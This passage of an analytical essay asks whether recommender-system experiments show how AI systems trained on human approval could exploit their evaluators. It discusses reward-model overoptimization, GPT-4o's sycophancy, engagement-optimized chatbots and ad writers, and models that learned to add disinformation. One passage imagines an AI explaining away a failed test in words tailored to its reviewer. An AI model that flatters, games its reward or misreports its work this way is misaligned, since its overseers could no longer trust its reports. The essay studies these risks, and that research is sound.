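In one of these experiments, Pinterest penalized Pins that people opened and closed within a second. Early results on the home feed improved overall, but longer measurement showed that the change was driving away some less regular users, who as a group were engaging less and returning less often. Wang and colleagues found that half a second was a better threshold for these users, and the revised penalty improved results for both regular and less regular users.

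Recommenders therefore have excellent information about what people click but much poorer information about what changes their behaviour over weeks. The retention gains may be small partly because such a weak signal is hard to learn from, and partly because reordering videos can do little to change when someone next opens an app. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

### How many people a test needs

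A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people that an A/B test needs in each group:

n = 16 × variance / effect²

Suppose the test includes enough people to have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose also that the standard deviation of watch time equals its mean, so people differ a great deal in how much they watch. For approval, each person says yes or no, so the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who approve. This is 0.25 when half of them approve.

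| Change to detect | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time up 0.07% | 16 / 0.0007² | about 33 million |
| Watch time up 0.85% | 16 / 0.0085² | about 221,000 |
| Watch time up 20% | 16 / 0.20² | 400 |
| Approval up from 50% to 50.425% | 16 × 0.25 / 0.00425² | about 221,000 |
| Approval up from 50% to 60% | 16 × 0.25 / 0.10² | about 400 |

A developer could confirm that a tactic raises approval from 50% to 60% with about 800 judgments (400 per group), whereas YouTube would need more than 440,000 users to confirm a 0.85% gain in watch time. The whole difference in the table comes from the size of the effect, not from human judgments being a clearer signal than watch time. A rise from 50% to 60% is a relative gain of 20%, and confirming a 20% gain in watch time would also take 400 users per group. A tactic that raised approval by a relative 0.85% would be as hard to detect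 as YouTube's improvement.

The comparison shows that large effects take little data to find. A mature recommender may have few left to find after years of testing, while a language model facing a new kind of evaluator may have many, although the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that any exist.

Feedback from a chatbot's users can be noisier than feedback from paid evaluators. Chatbot companies, including Chai and Meta, have run live tests on their users. In one experiment, Meta trained an assistant to attract "love" reactions, but only about 0.1% of messages received one. At that rate, detecting the reported 9.7% rise in love reactions would take about 1.7 million messages per group. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes groups of about a million messages, so the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from under 1% to almost 19%.

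The formula doesn't account for how much easier human judgments are to trace to a cause. An evaluator who rejects an answer is reacting to that answer, but a person who stays away from an app for two days may be reacting to any of the videos they saw, or to nothing in the app. The formula also describes a test between two finished versions, whereas a ranking model trained on billions of logged clicks can learn much weaker patterns in immediate reactions without anyone testing each pattern separately.

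### Searching against a model of the judge

Human judgments are too scarce to cover every answer that a language model writes during training, so the reward model scores most of them instead. It responds immediately and gives the same answer the same score every time, which removes the delay and much of the noise of human feedback. But the language model also learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates, including answers that no person would like.

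Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model is optimized more strongly against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models and scored its answers with the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

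They fitted one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. The constant α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. Both constants differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight in the RLHF objective.

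For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate how many answers produce a given d. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. It falls back to its starting level at d = 5, or about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for the best-of-n gold score using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

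Random error in the reward model can explain only part of this curve. If its score were the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any increase in the score would be a real improvement in quality. Progress would be slower, but the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

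More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Larger reward models were also less prone to overoptimization. The size of the language model made little difference, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They warned that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that are.

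Later researchers found the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 in place of a human judge, reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), researchers have since shown that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that, like best-of-n, select among a model's answers.

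Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the number of comparisons limits the search. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, more searching brings no further benefit, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are better. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted the best gold scores closely.

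Because of the logarithm, extra data helps little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only about 1.4. Doubling √log M requires raising M to the fourth power, which would take a developer from 300,000 comparisons to about 8 × 10²¹. If the same formula applied to a search for ways to win approval, a shortage of human labels would strictly limit how far the search could get.

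The limit may not hold for a capable AI system, for two reasons. First, Aouad and colleagues assume that the scores of different answers are independent and normally distributed, which makes a rare tactic with an enormous effect very unlikely. Second, they assume that all the system's information about the judge's preferences comes from the comparisons. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about flattery, salesmanship and the mistakes that reviewers make, so it may need very few comparisons to learn which tactics work on its evaluator, or none if someone tells it who the evaluator is.

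### Whose errors does the search find?

In the experiments with gold models, the gold model simulates a human judge whose preferences are correct by definition. When its score falls, the search has exploited the reward model rather than the simulated judge. People who label answers can choose ones that only appear to be what they want. The gold model can't reproduce that mistake, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

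Overoptimization is poor evidence that people are easy to fool. In some cases it protects them, because the search ends in bizarre text that a human reader would reject. A company that periodically collects fresh labels can correct errors that only the reward model makes, but not errors that the evaluators keep making. If most evaluators prefer a confident wrong answer, each new round of labels will train the reward model to score that answer higher.

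The Meta experiment shows how hard it can be to separate the two kinds of error. Users tended to leave a "love" reaction as a conversation ended, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the reward model learned this correlation. As developers gave the model's score more weight, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then to 2.8%, and the most heavily optimized version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't asked to leave. This looks like an error in the reward model, which credited the goodbye for users' reactions to the pleasant conversation before it. Yet the same version received 28% more love reactions from real users, so much of what it had learned did work on people, probably its more cheerful tone. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

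Some recommenders now also learn from a model of the user. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, point out that deployed systems such as OneRec in effect learn to match a ranking model's output rather than optimize long-term reward. Their own music recommender can simulate a listener's future responses and pick the track with the highest predicted return. More simulation raised the predicted return, but they ran no live test of whether real listeners responded better. As more recommenders work this way, their record will increasingly include errors that come from the models rather than from users.

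### GPT-4o in April 2025

The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users is the best-documented case of a company optimizing a language model on quick approval and then releasing it widely. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made better use of memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

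The offline evaluations and A/B tests generally looked good. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts, but its release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed them, so the company gave more weight to the users' response and went ahead with the release.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

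The episode shows that fast feedback can reward whatever pleases people immediately, even when the company and many of its users would reject the result a few days later. Slower feedback might not have solved the problem. The New York Times reported that one version had won its A/B tests because users came back more often, so a test of return visits might also have favoured flattery. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward and says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

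For the comparison with recommenders, how fast GPT-4o changed matters more than exactly why. Kuaishou's algorithm took about 100 days to raise app openings by 0.45%. A single update to GPT-4o changed how the model treated its users enough for OpenAI to notice within two days. The two changes are measured on different scales, but nothing in the retention experiments gave reason to expect such a visible shift from one release.

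### Which way the difference cuts

This difference does little to weaken the reassuring inference about immediate reactions. Recommenders have had far more data on clicks than any AI developer has on human judgments, so a lack of feedback is a poor explanation for their modest results on clicks. If existing videos offered an easy way to make nearly everyone click, ranking models would very probably have found it.

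Difficulty learning what works is a much better explanation for recommenders' small gains when influence builds up over weeks. In those cases, recommenders have had late and noisy signals and have explored cautiously, so small gains are only weak evidence that people resist such influence. An AI system that influenced its evaluator slowly would face many of the same difficulties, unless the evaluator's verdicts showed whether it was succeeding.

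An AI system can learn more from evaluators' verdicts when it gets more of them. During training, a few hundred are enough to reveal a tactic that adds 10 percentage points to approval, and a reward model can then apply the lesson to millions of answers. A deployed system that submits one report a week gets 52 verdicts a year. If it divided them equally between two tactics, it could reliably detect a difference only if their approval rates were about 40 points apart. Such a system would learn very little by trial and error, and the danger would come mainly from what it already knew about people. Recommenders have learned mostly by trial and error, so their record is of little help in estimating that danger.

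## Choosing from existing items or composing new text

A recommender's action space, the set of outputs it can choose among at one step, contains only existing items. Recommenders may have had modest effects partly because this set is too small to include anything that would have affected people much more strongly. If so, a system that can write anything could do more harm than the record of recommenders suggests.

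### How many outputs are there?

Ie and colleagues put YouTube's catalogue in 2019 at around 10^8 videos. Identifying one of them takes about 27 bits, or 27 yes-or-no questions. A language model writes by picking tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time from a fixed vocabulary. The last row of this table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 500 tokens, or nearly 400 English words.

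| Output | Number of possibilities | Bits needed to identify one |
|---|---|---|
| One video | 10^8 | 27 |
| An ordered list of ten videos | about 10^80 | 266 |
| A string of 500 tokens | 10^2500 | 8,305 |

The record of recommenders can still be relevant to language models despite these counts, because almost all of the 10^2500 strings are gibberish. If a model has, in effect, three sensible ways to continue after each token, there are 3^500, or about 10^239, sensible strings. Many of these differ in ways no reader would care about. If 100 words in an answer each have one harmless synonym, the synonyms alone produce about 10^30 versions of the same answer.

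Lists of videos also offer less variety than their number suggests. SlateQ, a method that Ie and colleagues tested on YouTube, calculates a list's long-term value from the value of each video and the chance that the person will choose it. The ranker can then score its few hundred candidates and put the best at the top, without comparing 10^80 lists. In the live test, the top three positions accounted for about 95% of engagement, so the order of the rest hardly mattered.

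A larger action space can make learning harder. In a simulation with 1,140 possible lists, Ie and colleagues tried a method that learned the value of each list separately. It raised engagement by 2.2% over random lists, while SlateQ raised it by 6.3% and took about a sixth of the time to train.

The number of possible outputs matters little to a system that has to try them one by one. If each output's effect on a person is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the best of N outputs is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average. That is about 6 for 10^8 videos and 107 for 10^2500 strings. But a system that has tried only a million outputs will have found one about 5 standard deviations above average, whichever set it is searching. The strings it hasn't tried don't help unless it has some reason to try them.

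A language model has learned about persuasion from its training text, so it can answer a reader's likely objection without having tested that exact answer on anyone. A larger set of possible outputs is useful to a system that can already predict roughly which outputs will work. The set of possible 500-token texts is larger than YouTube's catalogue but doesn't contain it, because the catalogue consists of videos. Those videos include the best work of many skilled people, which a language model may not be able to match.

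### How far best-of-n sampling moves a model

In best-of-n sampling, the reward model picks one of n replies that the language model writes, so no reply can become more than n times as likely as before. If the language model would write a particular manipulative reply once in a million attempts, best-of-4 will produce it at most four times in a million.

The formula given earlier for the KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, measures the overall change in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It gives 1.386 − 0.750, or 0.64 nats, for n = 4 and 2.773 − 0.938, or 1.84 nats, for n = 16.

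This formula is only an upper limit, although many researchers, including Gao and colleagues, have treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In their counterexample, a model gives only two answers, equally often, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same reply twice, as is usual with long replies. If no reply has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, the error for n = 4 is at most 0.0024 nats.

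Beirami and colleagues also proved that the chosen reply can beat a fresh one from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time when both are scored with the same reward, because the fresh reply has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best of them all. This limit is 80% for best-of-4 and 94% for best-of-16, so most of the possible improvement comes from the first few candidates.

By this measure, best-of-4 is much less selective than a recommender. If a ranker's 300 candidates were random draws from one distribution, showing only the best would produce a change of up to 4.7 nats. But a chatbot chooses again at every turn, so over ten replies best-of-4 can produce a change of up to 6.4 nats and make a particular conversation up to 4^10, or about a million, times as likely.

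### Systems that write for engagement

The Chai app, on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, used best-of-4 to hold its users' attention. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, that had been further trained on novels. They then trained a small reward model on millions of logged replies. The most successful version of the reward model predicted whether the user would keep talking and whether they would ask the chatbot to try again.

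Compared with the same chatbot without a reward model, this system made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of new users who came back on the thirtieth day by more than 30%. The two gains were not closely related. The version with the best retention, up 30.3%, made conversations only 16.8% longer. A version trained only to keep conversations going made them 23.6% longer but raised retention by just 12.1%.

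Going from 4 candidates to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but Irvine and colleagues stayed with 4 because extra candidates cost more and could make users wait. An added one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. None of their tests measured whether users were better off, and longer conversations may simply be more enjoyable. The results therefore show that a system that writes text can greatly increase engagement, but not that it exploited anyone.

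Meta has used clicks in a similar way to train a model that writes advertisements. Its advertisers had often tested different wordings of the same ad with everything else unchanged, so Meta had records of which wording got more clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how researchers trained a reward model on these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula, then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to write ads that scored highly. The method is RLHF with the clicks of thousands of Facebook users in place of each evaluator's choice. The model, AdLlama, tended to write too much, so the researchers had to add a penalty for length.

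For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 advertisers in the United States got suggestions from AdLlama or from a model trained only to imitate selected ads. The click-through rate, the share of ad views that lead to a click, was about 3.3% for advertisers with AdLlama and about 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase runs from under 1% to about 13%.

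AdLlama only partly determined what people saw. Advertisers could edit or ignore its suggestions, and Meta's delivery system favoured the versions that performed best. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, so some of the gain may have come from giving the delivery system more versions to choose from.

Neither experiment measured whether the text became less truthful as it became more engaging. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did, but mostly with simulated audiences. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 different people. Training then reinforced the version that most of the audience preferred. In one variant, the models also learned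 to predict the audience's reasons for choosing.

In the best-known result, Qwen's posts gained 7.5% in engagement after training, while disinformation rose by 188.6%. The 7.5% means that the trained model's posts beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons. The share of posts that GPT-4o judged to contain disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In one example, the trained model inflated the number of deaths in a news story. A recommender could have picked a story with more deaths, but it couldn't have changed the number.

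The link between winning and making false statements was inconsistent. After the same training, Llama's posts also won more often, but their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. One version of Qwen misrepresented products in 1.4% of its sales pitches, up from 0.9%, but won only 50.1% of comparisons, so misrepresentation can't have helped it much. Optimizing a model for an audience's approval can make it less truthful, even when it is instructed to be truthful, but the false statements may not be the reason the audience prefers it.

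El and Zou checked one of their results on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The simulated audience had preferred them in 55.9%. This suggests the simulation was a reasonable guide to which pitches people like, at least for that model and task.

### Why these gains look larger than YouTube's

In all of these tests, the system used for comparison also wrote its own text. The tests therefore measure the effect of optimizing a system that writes for a response, not how much better such a system does than one that chooses among existing items. Comparing these results with the gains of under 1% in YouTube's published experiments doesn't show that writing is far more powerful than choosing.

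The baselines were also much weaker than YouTube's well-tuned ranker. Chai compared its system with a chatbot that sent the first reply it generated, and Meta compared AdLlama with a model that had never been trained on clicks. Large gains were still easy to find at Chai. Giving the reward model more of each conversation as input added about 14%, and switching to a differently trained version of GPT-J made conversations 16% longer without any reward model.

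A system's apparent gain can depend on the baseline. In another simulation by Ie and colleagues, the best version of SlateQ produced 9.7% more engagement than random lists, but only 5.0% more than lists ranked by immediate engagement.

Gains from writing can be small when the baseline is stronger. In *HLLM-Creator*, Chen, Ran and colleagues (2025) had a language model write personalized titles for search ads on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok. Their reported advertising metric rose by 0.476% over a system that already used AI-written titles. Writing a separate title for every user and ad was impractical, so the model wrote for groups of users with similar interests. The researchers also filtered out titles that made false claims, although they thought such titles might be better tailored to users. The system therefore excluded some of the outputs most likely to exploit people.

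Results also depend on what a company measures. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), its finance chief, Susan Li, said that the largest improvement yet from a single update to the Reels ranker had increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%, and that better models of users and ads had increased ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3%. Both changes affected only the choice among existing items. The 8.3% gain in total clicks is larger than the 6.7% gain in click-through rate that AdLlama achieved by rewriting ads, although the two measures are different.

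A fair test would use the same people and the same metric to compare the best existing item for each person with the best newly written one, after similar effort on both. Without such a test, the difference between Chai's 70% and YouTube's 0.85% doesn't show how much writing adds.

### Creators respond to the ranker

The main objection to treating a recommender's action space as small is that its catalogue keeps changing. Creators see which videos do well and make more like them. The ranker doesn't make videos, but it rewards people who make the kind that gets engagement. Together, the company and its creators are therefore searching the space of everything people could film or write.

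Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, built a mathematical model of this process. Each creator decides how much to put into quality, q, and how much into tricks such as clickbait, g. In one version of the model:

engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

value to the user = q − g/t + α

Here γ, which is less than 1, sets how much effort tricks take compared with quality. t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value of a post with neither quality nor tricks. The platform recommends the post with the highest engagement among those worth at least zero to the user, because the user would skip anything worse.

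Suppose γ = 0.1, t = 2 and α = 1. A post with quality 5 and no tricks gets engagement of 5, costs 5 to make and is worth 6 to the user. A post with quality 1 and tricks 4 gets the same engagement but costs only 1.4 and is worth nothing to the user. Competition pushes creators towards the lower-cost post. To get more engagement than that, they have to add quality too, because more tricks alone would drive the user away, so clickbait and quality rise together in the model.

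Immorlica and colleagues show that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations would, and can get the platform less engagement than ranking by quality would. With a fixed catalogue, ranking by engagement would always produce the most engagement, so the platform's loss comes entirely from how creators respond.

Immorlica and colleagues also looked for the pattern in survey data from Twitter, in which 1,730 people described tweets from their own feeds. Tweets whose authors seemed angrier tended to have more likes. The correlation was weak, at 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological ones. The researchers treat anger as a trick and likes as a sign of quality. But anger may attract likes by itself, so this is weak evidence that quality and tricks are correlated.

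Finding engaging content through creators is slow, because a person has to make each video and wait to see how it does. But a huge number of people do this at once, and their work now reaches viewers quickly. According to Meta, more than half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed in mid-2026 were less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier. Some creators also use AI. 404 Media has reported that people trying to make money on Facebook post AI-generated "slop", which the ranker spreads because it increases engagement.

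Because creators are involved, the record of recommenders is better evidence about tactics that work on many people. Creators have had years to find any kind of headline or cliffhanger that could hold almost anyone's attention for hours, and a strong incentive to copy it. A limited catalogue is therefore a poor explanation for the modest effects of such tactics.

But creators have little reason to make anything for one person. If a creator earns $2 per thousand views and a video takes $20 worth of work, the video needs 10,000 views to break even. A language model can write 500 tokens for a single reader at a tiny fraction of that $20 cost.

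Writing for one reader is especially useful to a system that needs one person's approval. An AI system that has to report a failed test might explain why the failure is harmless, in words chosen to address doubts the reviewer raised last week. No recommender's catalogue contains that explanation, and no creator would profit from writing it. The record of recommenders therefore provides almost no evidence, reassuring or alarming, about how well such an exploit would work. Experiments in which models try to persuade individual people are a much better guide.

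### Feeds of AI-generated content

Recommenders have begun to rely on generated content. In September 2025, Meta launched a feed of short AI-generated videos, which it said in *Introducing Vibes* (2025) would become more personalized over time. OpenAI released its Sora app the same month. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), the company wanted some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok and YouTube.

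People still decide what to make for these feeds, and the ranker chooses among the results. According to a Meta help page, users can post only AI-generated videos to Vibes, and other people can remix them. Making a video no longer requires a camera or much time. This speeds up the creators' part of the search, but it doesn't let the recommender compose a video for a particular viewer.

Meta plans to go further by generating personalized content for its users. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that people would soon open the company's apps to find an AI that could "even generate great personalized content for you". In July, he told investors that new image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to posts from friends and creators.

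A recommender called "generative" may still choose from existing items. The Meta Generative Recommender, introduced in 2026, uses language models to predict the best ad for each person instead of scoring every ad separately, but it still chooses from ads that advertisers have already supplied.

Advertising may be the first field to combine writing and ranking. Nine million small businesses already use at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads, and a new tool helps them use the results of one ad to decide what to make next. AdLlama learned only once, from old ads, but Jiang and colleagues suggested that a later version could keep learning from the results of its own ads and try kinds of text missing from the historical data. Such a system would combine a language model's action space with a recommender's constant feedback.

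Cost may slow the spread of generated video. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app, about six months after releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. Text is much cheaper to generate, so ads and messages written for one person will probably become common before videos made for one person.

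If recommender feeds start generating text for individual users, results from those feeds will be much better evidence about AI systems that write for an evaluator. The live experiments people cite today mostly tested systems that chose among items other people had made, so they are a poor guide even to what the same companies' apps may soon be able to do.

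## How people change in response

People who use a recommender for years learn from it. Someone who has clicked on a hundred disappointing thumbnails may stop clicking on that kind, and the platform's later figures then reflect that learning. An evaluator who meets a trick for the first time hasn't had that practice. If recommenders have small effects partly because users have adjusted to them, those effects understate how easily a trick could mislead a new evaluator. But adjustment can also help a recommender, if people come to want whatever it offers.

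### Learning to ignore ads

Suppose Google shows one group of people more ads than another for three months. The two groups see different pages every day, and they may also come to feel differently about ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, explains why an ordinary A/B test has trouble separating these effects. This learned change is often much smaller than the direct effect of the different pages, and seasons or updates to the search engine can shift the direct effect by more than the learned change. The Google researchers found it basically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model.

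After showing one group of users more ads than another for months, Google shows both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they experienced earlier. If the users who had seen more ads now click 2% less often on identical pages, that 2% drop is the effect of what they learned from the earlier ads.

This design can't measure learning until the treatment ends, so the researchers added one that tracks learning as it happens. Each day, Google draws a fresh sample of browsers, identified by cookies, from a large pool that almost always gets the ordinary ads, and gives that sample the treatment for one day only. It then compares the sample with browsers that have had the treatment since the start. Both groups get the same treatment that day and differ only in their past exposure to it.

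In ten experiments that varied the number of ads and how Google ranked them, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Exponential curves with a shared learning rate fitted the changes reasonably well. A typical study lasted about three months.

People learned to click on ads less or more often, depending on how relevant their earlier ads had been and on the quality of the pages those ads linked to. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) calls the decline "ads blindness" and the increase "ads sightedness". The long-term effects on phones were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years, which it says was good for both users and the business.

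These people needed no warning about bad ads, which are obvious as soon as the page loads, but an evaluator who approves a false report may never find out that it was false. If good ads make people more willing to click, an effect called sightedness, a long run of honest reports may also make an evaluator more willing to approve the next one, even if it is false.

### A gain that becomes a loss

The exponential pattern means that a test's result can depend heavily on when it ends. Suppose a change to a ranker raises clicks by 5% at first, its effect eventually settles at −1%, and the gap between the current effect and the final one halves every 30 days. After t days, the effect in percent is

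E(t) = −1 + 6 × 2^(−t/30)

| Measurement | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| At the start | +5.0% |
| Average over the first 14 days | +4.1% |
| On day 60 | +0.5% |
| On day 90 | −0.25% |
| Average over the first 90 days | +1.5% |
| Eventually | −1.0% |

The effect turns negative after 30 × log₂ 6, or about 78 days. A company that runs a two-week test sees a 4.1% gain and ships the change. Even a three-month test shows a gain if the company averages over the whole period, because the early gains outweigh the later losses. Total clicks stay above what the old ranker would have produced until about day 259.

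The −1% figure reflects how exploitable users are after they have had months to adjust, so the 5% figure is closer to what applies to an evaluator who sees the trick once.

Few changes to real platforms seem to reverse in this way. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, with 15 platforms represented, who largely agreed that a short-term gain rarely becomes a long-term loss. In 95% of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft's researchers found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

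The Netflix comparison would have missed the example above, where the effect is still positive on day 60. Companies also tend to end tests early when the effect is very large, so long experiments mostly involve moderate effects. Still, the comparison is good evidence against assuming that most of the gains recorded for recommenders vanish.

The known exceptions matter more here than their number suggests, because several involve exploits. Facebook removed some of its quality controls for a random group of users, and the biggest impact came from no longer demoting clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it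 had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. The workshop's experts thought that published work overstates how common such reversals are, because surprising results get more attention. Even so, early and late effects are most likely to differ for content like clickbait.

A fall in use doesn't prove that people have become harder to fool, since they may have left. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Averages over the remaining users can hide such losses. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by adding an artificial effect to click data from 41,768 users. The simulated change increased clicks at first but drove some users away. The long-term effect on each remaining user was close to zero,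 while the total value of the users fell. Leaving protects evaluators less than it protects app users, because an employee who reviews an AI system's work can't leave as easily as someone can close an app.

According to the experts, a change in ranking can take around a month to produce half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If an effect starts at zero and follows the same kind of curve, a two-week test will show only 28% of it on the last day and 15% on average. Short tests of return visits may therefore understate how ranking affects people's habits. Short test length can't explain every small result, because the return-visit experiment at Kuaishou ran until the gain levelled off.

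### Users who try to steer the algorithm

People also adjust their behaviour on purpose. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether people do this to influence what an algorithm will recommend. They analysed 657 participants, who each had two five-minute listening sessions. The player chose songs at random, so participants' behaviour did not affect what they heard.

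Only the instructions varied. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and the rest believed the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third no information.

Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered most. The listening-time group used them less than people who had no information about the algorithm, although its instructions never mentioned likes. Cen and colleagues argue that people who were merely trying to please the experimenters would not have changed behaviour that the instructions left out. Participants who expected personal recommendations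 gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, and skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants ever "talk" to the algorithms on their own platforms or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% as clearly describing such behaviour, 28% as not describing it and 25% as unclear. The 47% is a rough figure, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and the sample was not representative of the public. Some participants said they gave a thumbs-up to songs they disliked to hear similar bands. Others opened links in a private browser window to keep them out of their profile.

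Some of the behavior a recommender records is users' deliberate attempts to influence what it shows them. A rise in likes after an update may mean that people enjoy the new recommendations, or that they are working harder to correct them. But people who know how a system learns don't necessarily resist what it shows. Much of their steering helps the system serve them, and someone who watches a video in a private window to keep it from affecting later recommendations has still watched it.

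Evaluators can use the same knowledge more directly. An evaluator who knows that ratings will train the next model can reject a flattering answer they enjoyed, provided they recognize the flattery.

### When adaptation helps the system

People don't seem to gradually learn to resist ranking altogether. If they did, a ranked feed would lose its advantage over one that shows the newest posts first. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that several platforms have kept some users on mostly chronological feeds for long periods. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms and returned less often, and the differences lasted for months or years. In 2020, three months on such a feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016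 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

These differences are far larger than the gains of under 1% from single updates, as one would expect if many small improvements add up. They show that ranking still affects users after years of experience with it. They don't show exploitation, since people may use a ranked feed more because it is better.

A recommender could increase engagement further by changing what people want. Carroll and colleagues simulated this in 2022. Each simulated user's preference was a direction on a circle, and users got more value from items that pointed the same way. Users started with similar preferences and gradually adopted ones that they expected the feed to satisfy. In some parts of the circle, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose preferences had moved there.

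The researchers compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. The long-term recommender got more engagement (7.49 versus 5.71) but pushed users' preferences much further from where they had started. The researchers then scored the items users chose by those users' original preferences, and the long-term recommender scored −0.08 while the short-term one scored 1.99. The extra engagement had come from changing what people wanted. Adding a reward for staying close to users' original preferences and to those they would have developed with random recommendations lowered the long-term recommender's engagement to 5.28 but raised its score by the original preferences to 6.21.

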